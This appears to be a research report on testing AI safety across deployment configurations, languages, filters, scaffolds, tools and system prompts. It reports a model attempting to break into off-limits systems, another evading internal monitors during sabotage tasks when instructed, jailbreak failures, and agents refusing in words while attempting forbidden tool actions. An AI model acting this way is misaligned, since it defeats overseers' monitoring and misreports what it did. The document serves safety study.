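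A billing bot normally isn't high-risk. The main requirement for it is that customers know they are talking to a machine.

Separate rules cover changes to the model itself. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that retrains a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most retraining by deployers uses far less, and editing a system prompt uses none. The original developer must tell companies that build on its model about the model's capabilities and limits, but the AI Act doesn't specifically require most of those companies to safety-test what they build around it.

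### Whether deployers can test their own products

A deployer has a big advantage because it knows its own configuration. The Kenyan phone company has one system prompt and a fixed set of tools. If it tests English, Swahili and a mixture of the two at three conversation lengths, it has nine configurations, or 1,800 conversations at 200 prompts each. The company already employs Swahili speakers who know what customers ask and can recognise a bad answer.

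The company deploying the bot has less access than the model's developer. It can test the finished bot from the outside, but it usually can't inspect the model's weights, private reasoning or safety filters, so it may struggle to trace a bad answer to its cause. The developer might also update a filter without telling the company that it needs to test again.

Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle to testing in specialised work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that the methods needed to evaluate general-purpose AI in policing don't exist yet, and recommends that police forces pause operational use until they do. Judging an AI summary of witness statements, for example, takes knowledge of both police work and how language models fail. An organisation as large as a police force might eventually manage this, but a five-person software company probably won't.

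The policing paper also objects to releasing first and learning from use. It argues that once staff depend on a system and managers have promised savings, the system becomes hard to withdraw, so evaluation can't realistically catch up later. The GPT-4o case is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But OpenAI had the previous version ready and could watch the results itself, while a police force may have neither a replacement nor a quick way to notice errors.

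Developers could help deployers test by supplying test prompts, warning them before updates and sharing more detail about filters. They could also require test results before giving a deployer access to riskier tools. Deployers would then test part of the long tail of configurations, without the developer having to see every system prompt.

### Internal use before release

Restrictions on a public launch don't cover a developer's own use of a model beforehand. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes three risks during this period: someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or internal work. Tests run after internal use begins can't prevent harm that use has already caused. METR supports testing before public release, but also wants developers to test for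 dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

Internal use is also a deployment configuration, often with more powerful tools and fewer safeguards than customers get. The Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. When it later simulated the same kind of exercise without those safeguards, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

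In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before giving broad internal access. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra and similar models had to undergo an alignment evaluation that could block their internal use, and that it monitored their complete runs, including their reasoning. It had also held back some larger training runs until it had stricter security for them.

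That monitoring depends partly on finding evidence in models' written reasoning of what they intend to do, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI hasn't reported Astra evading monitors without being told to, and Astra broke security rules less often than Sol in OpenAI's other tests.

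## Whether safety in English carries over to other languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into other languages and found that GPT-4 complied up to 79% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues then found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) describe both results in a review of 50 studies and conclude that a gap remains.

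Those early results suggested that models are less safe in languages with less training text. Later work showed that this pattern is much less reliable. Some models fail most often in English, and part of the measured difference between languages comes from bad translations and errors in judging the responses.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

Suppose a model fails 12% of the requests in a Swahili safety test. The model might do badly in every language, it might handle Swahili badly in particular, the requests might be unusually hard, or a few of them might have been mistranslated. The failure rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

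A Stanford University team tried to separate them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* The team used Deng's 315 harmful requests, each in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. It sent every version ten times to each of 61 model configurations, and GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million responses.

The researchers borrowed their method from exam design. Item response theory estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, so that a student who got hard questions doesn't look weak. Here the student is a model configuration, and the right answer is a safe response. The chance that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ is

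$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket is the model's robustness and the second is the difficulty of the request:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's general robustness
- $\delta_{jL}$ is how much more or less robust this model is in this language
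- $\beta_i$ is how hard the request is in English
- $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty that the language adds for every model and request
- $\tau_{iL}$ is a gap specific to this request in this language
- $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. In an invented example, $\theta = 2$, $\beta = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$, and the Swahili values are $\delta = -0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

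| Request | Robustness minus difficulty | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | $2 - (-1) = 3$ | 4.7% |
| Swahili, no specific gap | $1.5 - (-0.5) = 2$ | 11.9% |
| Swahili, with $\tau = 1.5$ | $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ | 37.8% |

The remedy depends on which term is responsible. If $\delta$ is the problem, the developer should look at its model's training in Swahili. A large $\tau$ affects one request, so the sensible first step is to have a Swahili speaker read the translation.

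The data alone don't determine how much of a failure is due to $\gamma$ and how much to $\tau$. The researchers therefore assumed that most specific gaps are close to zero, and they used 40 requests that behave similarly in every language as fixed points. In their simulations, this choice worked well when some requests were harder in other languages and some were easier, but it did worse than picking at random when half the requests were harder and none were easier. The raw failure rates don't depend on the assumption or the fixed points, so they are firmer evidence than the estimates of $\gamma$ and $\tau$.

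Still, the estimates support part of the old rule. After allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, where testers know least, models also more often gave a safe response on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next, so a test that sends each request only once is least dependable there.

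### Models that failed most in English

The unexpected result was that 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest failure rate in English.

| Family | Models tested | Failure rate across all ten languages | Worst in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o mini; GPT-4.1 mini and nano | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku; Haiku 4.5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | Six Flash and Flash-Lite versions, from 2.0 to 3 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
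| Grok | Grok 4 Fast and 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

Grok accounts for most of the reversal. Its configurations failed on 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones, and without reasoning the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Grok's English failure rates are high enough to make English the least safe language when all 61 configurations are pooled, though most configurations did worse in some other language. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier research would predict.

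Grok may seem safer in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the language well enough to give dangerous answers. The researchers had a cheaper model look for responses in which Grok seemed not to have understood the language, which it found in 2.2% of cases across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing these cases changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English was still at least 6 points higher than in the other three languages. When the researchers read 300 requests and responses from models with the reversal, they saw detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. Their check would catch a response saying that the model can't read Javanese, but it could miss a refusal from a model that partly understands a request and refuses because the request seems suspicious.

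The researchers repeated the experiment with a second set of requests, produced by a different translation process. English was again worst for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal, and eight GPT configurations now did. The researchers take this as evidence that the reversal isn't specific to one model family or one test. It also means that a model's worst language can change with the requests, so testers can't rely on identifying that language once and then monitoring it.

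The 61 configurations cover only 16 models, most of them run with four sampling settings that had little effect on their estimated robustness. With one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 did worst in English. All 16 are small or inexpensive models, and several are generations behind what their developers now offer. The study shows that safety can be worse in English, but it provides little evidence about whether this is true of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

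### The safety institutes' joint test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test with far more human checking, run by government safety institutes from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Both a model and people judged the responses, and the institutes used the human judgment when the two disagreed.

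The institutes don't reveal which model got which results, but on average 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates were generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. A response also had to be relevant to count as acceptable, so some of this gap may come from irrelevant responses rather than unsafe ones. For example, one model answered a Telugu question about a man's family by describing an invented film career, then switched to English to discuss the actress Reese Witherspoon.

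Averages over all topics hid larger differences on individual topics. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, especially outside English, and at least one model gave acceptable responses only about 50% of the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text, so a scarcity of text can't be the whole explanation. The order was reversed on privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

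The choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same kind of harm. A developer therefore can't apply a Swahili safety figure from somebody else's study to its own model.

These results come from one run per language, and most languages had few annotators. The institutes translated only part of the material for some languages. Cantonese, for example, had no jailbreak prompts, so its fairly good results exclude the category with the worst results in other languages.

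### Errors from judges and translations

A model judge can be wrong often enough to create or hide a gap of this size. Vij and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones, compared with at most 5% of English ones. The disagreements usually arose when a response began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In one case, a user had a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal considerations and explained what the sample would need. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator thought the level of detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

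GPT-5.2 did better as the judge in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, where it agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of a sample. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the same responses from GPT-4o mini, the failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. This 3.1-point increase is larger than many differences between languages, so a developer should use the same judge throughout.

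Translation causes subtler errors. When a request loses its harmful meaning, the results no longer show how models treat the original, and they don't always make the models look safer. In Bengali, the Stanford team's request about hot-wiring a car without setting off the alarm became one about warming up a car, and the judge marked 57% of the responses unsafe. Perhaps the translation removed the word that would have prompted a refusal but left enough about the alarm for the answers to look criminal. In Chinese, a request about drugging someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it, and models responded safely 91% of the time.

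One request like this can distort the results for a whole category. The researchers report that the largest specific gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. The hot-wiring request accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Without those seven, the average gap for theft in the top 100 falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, which is near the bottom of the list. Mistranslation may not fully explain the hot-wiring gaps, because the Thai version's gap was almost as large as the Bengali version's, and the Thai version isn't among the six severe mistranslations the researchers identified.

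Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the translations they rated, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the specific gaps. Bad translations seem to cause a few extreme results rather than the general pattern.

An accurate translation can still be a poor test. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated requests with extreme gaps and thought 12 had lost something cultural, such as a reference to American social security numbers or a tone that sounded less threatening in the other language. The institutes had a similar problem with a Cantonese copyright question about *The Waste Land*. The annotators applied Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired, so no infringement was possible.

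Some requests were poor tests in English too. GPT-5.2 rated the wording of 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful requests as benign or mostly harmless. One was about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing such a request counts as safe behavior, so a model that refuses these requests more often in Thai than in English looks safer in Thai.

### Evidence from inside the models

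Translation and judging errors would matter less if researchers could see whether a model recognises harm in another language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tried this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, using open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Native speakers corrected every translation.

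As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The difference, $r_{\text{en}}$, is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. They calculated the same difference for another language, $r_L$, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

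$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%.$$

A score of 100% means that harmful prompts in another language push the model as far in the English refusal direction as harmful prompts in English do. A score of zero means they don't push it in that direction, and a negative score means they push it the opposite way. Of the 12 combinations of language and model that the researchers tabulate, 11 scored below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Swahili in Mistral scored −7%, so the exception depends on the model as well as the language.

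The researchers also rewrote the prompts to fit local culture. This changed the scores by only a few points, which suggests that unfamiliar cultural references weren't the main obstacle.

A low score doesn't prove that a model will comply, because the score measures internal signals rather than responses. The model might still refuse requests in Hausa in a way that the English refusal direction doesn't capture. The researchers also cite earlier studies that found the refusal direction shared across languages, though those studies relied mainly on languages with more text. The result is best read as a reason to doubt that English safety training automatically carries over to languages like Hausa.

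Safety seems to carry over better between similar languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, but that transfer was better between close relatives such as Polish and Czech, or Portuguese and Spanish.

### Differences that refusal tests miss

Nearly all of this research tests whether a model refuses, but a model can refuse equally well in two languages and still treat their speakers differently. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, draws on a sample of 309,815 conversations in the 20 most common languages on claude.ai, all of which involved a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values its replies expressed, and the researchers reduced the labels to four scales.

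Languages differed most on two of those scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. Replies in Hindi and Arabic were the warmest, with more praise for the user's ideas. Replies in English and Russian challenged assumptions and asked for evidence more. The researchers controlled for topic, task and the values users expressed, so the difference isn't simply that Hindi speakers ask for different things.

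Anthropic suggests that two people who ask a model about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of the plan. The difference could be ordinary politeness, since norms vary between languages, and the company says it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable. But if a future update makes a model too agreeable, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did, the problem could be worse in some languages that its developer doesn't check.

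The scale closest to refusal, which runs from deference to caution, was one of the two most stable across languages. Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, and Claude may label text less accurately in some languages than in others, so people who speak the languages need to confirm modest differences like these.

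### Why filters need their own tests

A product's filter is often a separate model with its own training data, so it may be weak in different languages from the main model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes one such filter, explains that a high score in English doesn't show that a filter works in other languages. The filter may understand a language without having been trained to tell safe from unsafe text in it. The paper measures missed harm and wrongly blocked text separately, because a filter that blocked most Swahili messages would be useless even though it missed very little harm.

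Some filters carry over well. *CREST* (2025) reports that a filter worked nearly as well in low-resource languages it wasn't trained on as in those it was. In both cases, the developers tested their own filters and had an interest in good results.

Large models can also act as filters, and Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tested five of them this way in 18 languages. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of unsafe text that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect filter. One test used general harms and mostly translated material. The other drew on the AI rules of countries where people speak each language. GPT-5.2 had the best average on the second test:

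| Language | General harms, prompts | Local rules, prompts | Local rules, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Hindi | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Japanese | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

A developer that ran only the general test would conclude that language hardly matters, but scores varied more on the test with local rules. There, Arabic scored slightly better than English on users' prompts but much worse on models' responses. Ma and colleagues attribute the differences partly to how much text each language has, but French did about as badly as Hindi despite having much more text. The items on local rules differ between languages, so the French set may have been harder.

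Another option is to translate everything into English and use an English filter. Lemofouet and colleagues report a study in which this beat multilingual filters in most low-resource languages. But translation can remove the harmful meaning here too, and some of the research they reviewed found that filters trained on data that had simply been translated did worse on Singapore's mixture of English and local languages.

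Separate tests of the model and the filter don't replace a test of the two together. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 5% of harmful Swahili requests and the filter misses 20% of unsafe Swahili text (both figures are invented). If the two failures are unrelated, unsafe responses to 1% of the requests will reach the user. But if the model fails mainly on slang that the filter also misses, the rate could be close to 5%.

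### From seven languages to an eighth

Anthropic tests harmful requests in seven languages, and it would be useful to know what those results imply about an eighth. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, the Stanford team ran a similar experiment, hiding all the results for one language and predicting them from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe response picked at random from the hidden language, the formula rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time on average. Guessing would achieve 50%, and using only each model's overall failure rate achieved 70%.

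Models and requests that cause trouble in some languages tend to cause trouble in others. Much of the formula's success in predicting this may come from knowing which requests are hard, and the researchers didn't compare the formula with a request's plain average in the other languages. The specific gaps, $\tau$, didn't improve the predictions, because estimating a gap in a language requires data from that language.

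The 87.5% figure also measures only whether the formula ranks responses correctly. If every request were much more dangerous in the hidden language, the ranking could stay the same while the failure rate tripled. A developer can therefore use seven languages to predict which requests are most likely to fail in an eighth, but can't predict the overall failure rate as confidently.

A guess about that rate is more trustworthy for some languages than for others. If the eighth language were picked at random from the same group as the other seven, it would have a one in eight chance of being the worst. But developers don't choose languages at random, and those they leave out are more likely to have little text and few qualified testers. The seven are a reasonable guide to Spanish because they include French, a close relative. They also include Arabic, which is related to Amharic. But Amharic retained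 almost none of the English refusal signal in the small models that Oppong and colleagues studied, so a good average across the seven is weak evidence about Amharic.

None of these studies gives a developer a safe margin to add for an untested language. The institutes found a gap of 10 to 15 points, but this was in two older models, and the figure excludes larger gaps on jailbreaks. Before relying on a guess, the developer could take the requests that failed in the first seven languages, have a native speaker translate them, and send each one several times. This fairly small test would show whether the known weak spots also exist in the eighth language, although it would overstate the failure rate in ordinary use and miss any weakness found only in that language.

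## Whether a model's safety carries over to wrappers and tools

A developer that tests harmful requests in seven languages may still use only one or two wrappers, such as the bare API and its own chat app. Deployers then add their own system prompts, scaffolds and tools. If these additions rarely affect safety, results from a few wrappers will apply to most others. Recent studies seem to disagree about this, but they changed different parts of the wrapper and counted different things as failures.

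### Direct use and three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, in the versions available in February 2026. The scaffolds were simple versions of common designs:

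- A ReAct loop lets the model reason, use a tool, read the result and continue, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text.
- A critic scaffold sends the model's answer to a second copy of the model, which looks for bias, flattery and factual errors. The first copy may then revise its answer once.
- A map-reduce scaffold has the model break a question into smaller ones. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one small question without seeing the original. A final call sees the original question and combines the workers' answers.

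The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench mainly tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, known as over-refusal. All except the over-refusal questions were multiple choice, so a "safe" answer was usually just the correct option.

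Gringras registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result. He made some changes afterwards, such as adding Mistral and replacing his original sycophancy questions after realising that they didn't test sycophancy.

| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from direct use, in points | Range across the six models |
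|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | – | – |
| ReAct loop | 75.1% | −0.8 | −2.8 to +2.4 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −3.9 to +3.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −15.5 to +0.9 |

The ReAct loop and the critic changed the average by less than one percentage point, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 cases.

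### How splitting a question changed it

The drop in scores under map-reduce came from BBQ and TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, although Gringras had predicted that scaffolds would make no difference there. Map-reduce improved the average score on the over-refusal questions.

The main suspected cause is that the workers rarely receive the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. Suppose a question describes an older and a younger man in a phone shop and asks which one was confused, and the correct option is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A worker might receive only "Which man is more likely to struggle with a phone?" and choose the older one. The final call receives the correct option, but also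 the worker's confident wrong answer. On questions like this, DeepSeek chose the biased answer 2.7% of the time when asked directly and 28.9% of the time with map-reduce.

Gringras tested this explanation by giving the options back to every worker on 200 questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. So the missing options probably explain most of the drop in some models but not in others.

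Removing the multiple-choice options can change a score even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment with five of the models, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without. GPT-5.2 did best with options, and Opus did best without them. Some of the gap between the two formats may come from the scoring, because Gringras used an answer key for multiple-choice answers and a model judge for the others.

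The 7.3-point drop is a poor estimate of how much more harm a real map-reduce product would do, because people rarely give a chatbot lettered options. But a product that splits tasks could lose other information that matters for safety, such as a user's age or a deployer's rule against giving medical advice, and a test of the bare model wouldn't reveal this.

### Small averages and opposite effects

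The results for the ReAct loop and the critic are the best evidence for testing only a few wrappers. If a developer's model is used in 20 products that only add a loop or a second check, testing two or three of them might be enough. Gringras also calculated that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in his results, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because some benchmarks are harder than others.

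The sycophancy results support testing each wrapper. Map-reduce lowered the rate at which Opus resisted the user's opinion from 49.0% to 32.2%, but raised Llama 4's rate from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across the five models compared, which did not include Gemini, was only +0.4 points. Ignoring direction, the average change was about 9 points. A developer that relied on the overall average would expect almost no change and could be badly wrong about its own model.

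One possible reason for the opposite effects is that splitting a question sometimes removes the user's opinions from the workers' inputs. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its smaller questions about half the time, and Llama 4 did so about a quarter of the time. Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of the cases where it repeated them and 46.0% of the cases where it didn't. Gringras noticed this pattern after seeing the data, and the two groups of cases contain different questions, so this is only a plausible explanation.

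An average can also hide harm within a single benchmark. With the critic, models' accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ questions where the passage didn't contain the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% where it did. A bot with this critic might avoid stereotypes but refuse to say which customer had complained, even when the complaint named him.

A developer only needs results for its own model, and it may be able to group wrappers by what they do to a request. Opus lost 2.0 points with the ReAct loop and 1.3 with the critic, both of which keep the whole question, but 15.5 with map-reduce. Gringras also tried a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, in which the workers do see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with this version and 28 with his own. Four points is just two questions, so this isn't precise, but it suggests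 that what reaches each worker matters more than the name of the scaffold. Grouping wrappers this way would still have missed the critic's effect on BBQ.

Gringras worked alone and built his software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. He took precautions against favouring it. When he left Opus out, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points. He says an independent team should repeat the study with software built with another model.

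A bigger limitation is that the benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy rather than severe harm. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions were unsafe requests that a model should refuse. The ReAct loop also had few chances to affect the results, because the model called a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. The loop's small average effect therefore isn't good evidence about agents that receive harmful requests and have useful tools.

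### Harmful requests with and without tools

Studies that focus on harmful requests have found larger effects. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that can read images. Each test paired an image with a harmful request, such as asking how to pickpocket the person in a photo. The models answered once without tools and once in a ReAct loop, where they could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image and run code.

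All 11 models refused less often when they had tools. The rate of failing to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 (14.6% to 16.8%) to 12.6 points for GLM-5V-Turbo (38.7% to 51.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.8% to 25.5%. These rates measure only whether the models refused in words, so they don't show whether the models would take harmful actions.

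The researchers then tested which part of the configuration was responsible. On five proprietary models, the tools added 3.8 points with short instructions and 4.2 with more structured ones, so the layout of the prompt wasn't the main cause. They also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. Failure rates were almost the same, at 34.0% and 34.2%, which suggests the effect didn't depend on what the tool showed the model.

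Takehi and colleagues suspect that the harmful request gets lost among tool results. Failures became more common as models made more tool calls, but this is weak evidence because a model that is already complying would also tend to keep using tools. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced the failure rate by 7.6%, which is better evidence. Deployers could add this step to a wrapper quite easily.

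Tools can have a much larger effect when the request is to do something harmful rather than explain it. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues took harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark and moved them from chat to tool use in steps. This table shows how often four of their eight open-weight models refused, and the average for all eight.

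| Model | Chat | Agent-style system prompt, no tools | Tools available, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Average of all eight | 92.2% | 94.3% | 76.5% | 53.0% |

An agent-style system prompt made little difference by itself, but refusals fell when tools were available, even though the model was told to reply in words. A developer that tests chat with tools switched off could miss this drop. The chat results also don't predict which models will do badly with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but their refusal rates differed by 68 points with tools.

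Rodríguez and colleagues scored the chat replies with a model judge, but once tools were available they scored by looking for calls to the harmful functions. This difference may explain some of the fall from 94.1% to 9.6%, though it's hard to see how it could explain all of it.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at requests that a model had already refused in chat. They gave five open-weight models tools for finance, healthcare, education and law, such as one that changes a student's grade. Fixed rules then checked each tool call for forbidden actions. Their main measure was

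$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}.$$

Llama-3.1-70B refused about 292 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but with tools it made an unsafe call on about 67 of those 292, a divergence of 23%. Divergence in the other models ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Adding jailbreak-style pressure increased divergence for Qwen and Mistral but not for the other three models.

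A low score can also mean that a model rarely uses tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool-use prompts also named the tools to use, while the chat prompts didn't mention any, so the study measures the combined effect of having tools and being asked to use them. This combination is realistic, because users of agents often ask for specific actions, but we can't attribute the whole gap to the tools.

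Other researchers have also found weaker safety in agents. *SafeArena* (2025) reports that several models had low refusal rates on harmful web tasks, even though models such as GPT-4o had extensive safety training. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that the same model, given the same user request, was substantially less safe in an agent's format than in a chatbot's.

The change in a model's failure rate from chat to agent varies too much for a developer to use a standard correction. A chat failure rate of 5% could become 7% in one agent and 50% in another. The most practical response is to run the same harmful requests with the tools attached, testing tools that only read information separately from tools that can change something.

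### How much a system prompt can change

Nearly all deployers write a system prompt, even if many never write a scaffold. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how much the prompt's wording matters. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and computer infrastructure, and sent them harmful requests, most of which used jailbreaks. The basic system prompt described the job and the tools. A second version also told the model to check that each action was authorised, and a third told it to use the tools proactively. The table shows how often each model attempted no forbidden action.

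| Model | Basic prompt | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 points and Claude's by 21. The third version told the assistant to look things up before answering, which isn't malicious and is something plenty of companies would do. Safety instructions helped every model, as they did on average in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but didn't make the models reliably safe.

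DeepSeek seems to have become safer when encouraged to use tools, mainly because it used them less. The share of its runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and a run without a call can't break a rule about calls. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that most of the difference in safety between models also comes from how often they call tools, because all six were safe in only 11% to 24% of the runs where they called at least one. That comparison is a little unfair to the safer models, because in four of the six fields any call to a tool that retrieves data counted as forbidden, so not calling it was the right response.

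A model's written reply can also misrepresent its actions. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but also attempted a forbidden action in 211 of them. A judge that read only the final reply would have marked those 211 runs as safe.

Instructions inside a scaffold can matter as much as the system prompt. Gringras ran the same chain of four model calls with different wording. With minimal instructions, accuracy on BBQ changed by less than 4 points for every model. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Because the number of calls stayed the same, the wording caused the difference. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, which xAI blamed on a few added instructions, may be an example of the same problem in a public product.

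A developer can't test every deployer's prompt, but it can measure how easily prompts change its model's behaviour. It could run the same tests with basic, cautious and pushy prompts, then report the range of results as well as the average. A model with a narrow range is a safer choice for deployers whose prompts the developer will never see. These tests can be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira planned 17,496 runs, collected their data in two days and paid about $120 for access to the models. But their tools were much simpler than a real company's, and a realistic copy of a deployer's software would cost far more to build.

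### Sampling settings, compression and fine-tuning

There is less evidence on sampling settings, but it is more reassuring. Sampling settings made little difference in the Stanford team's study of languages, though a small average effect doesn't rule out a larger effect on rare failures. Gringras used a temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it, so his results don't show what happens at the higher temperatures many products use.

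Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Gringras tested a version of Llama 4 that uses eight bits for each number but didn't test a more precise version for comparison, so his study can't show whether compression contributed to Llama's unusual results. A deployer that compresses a model further should at least rerun the tests it already has, since it can send both versions identical requests.

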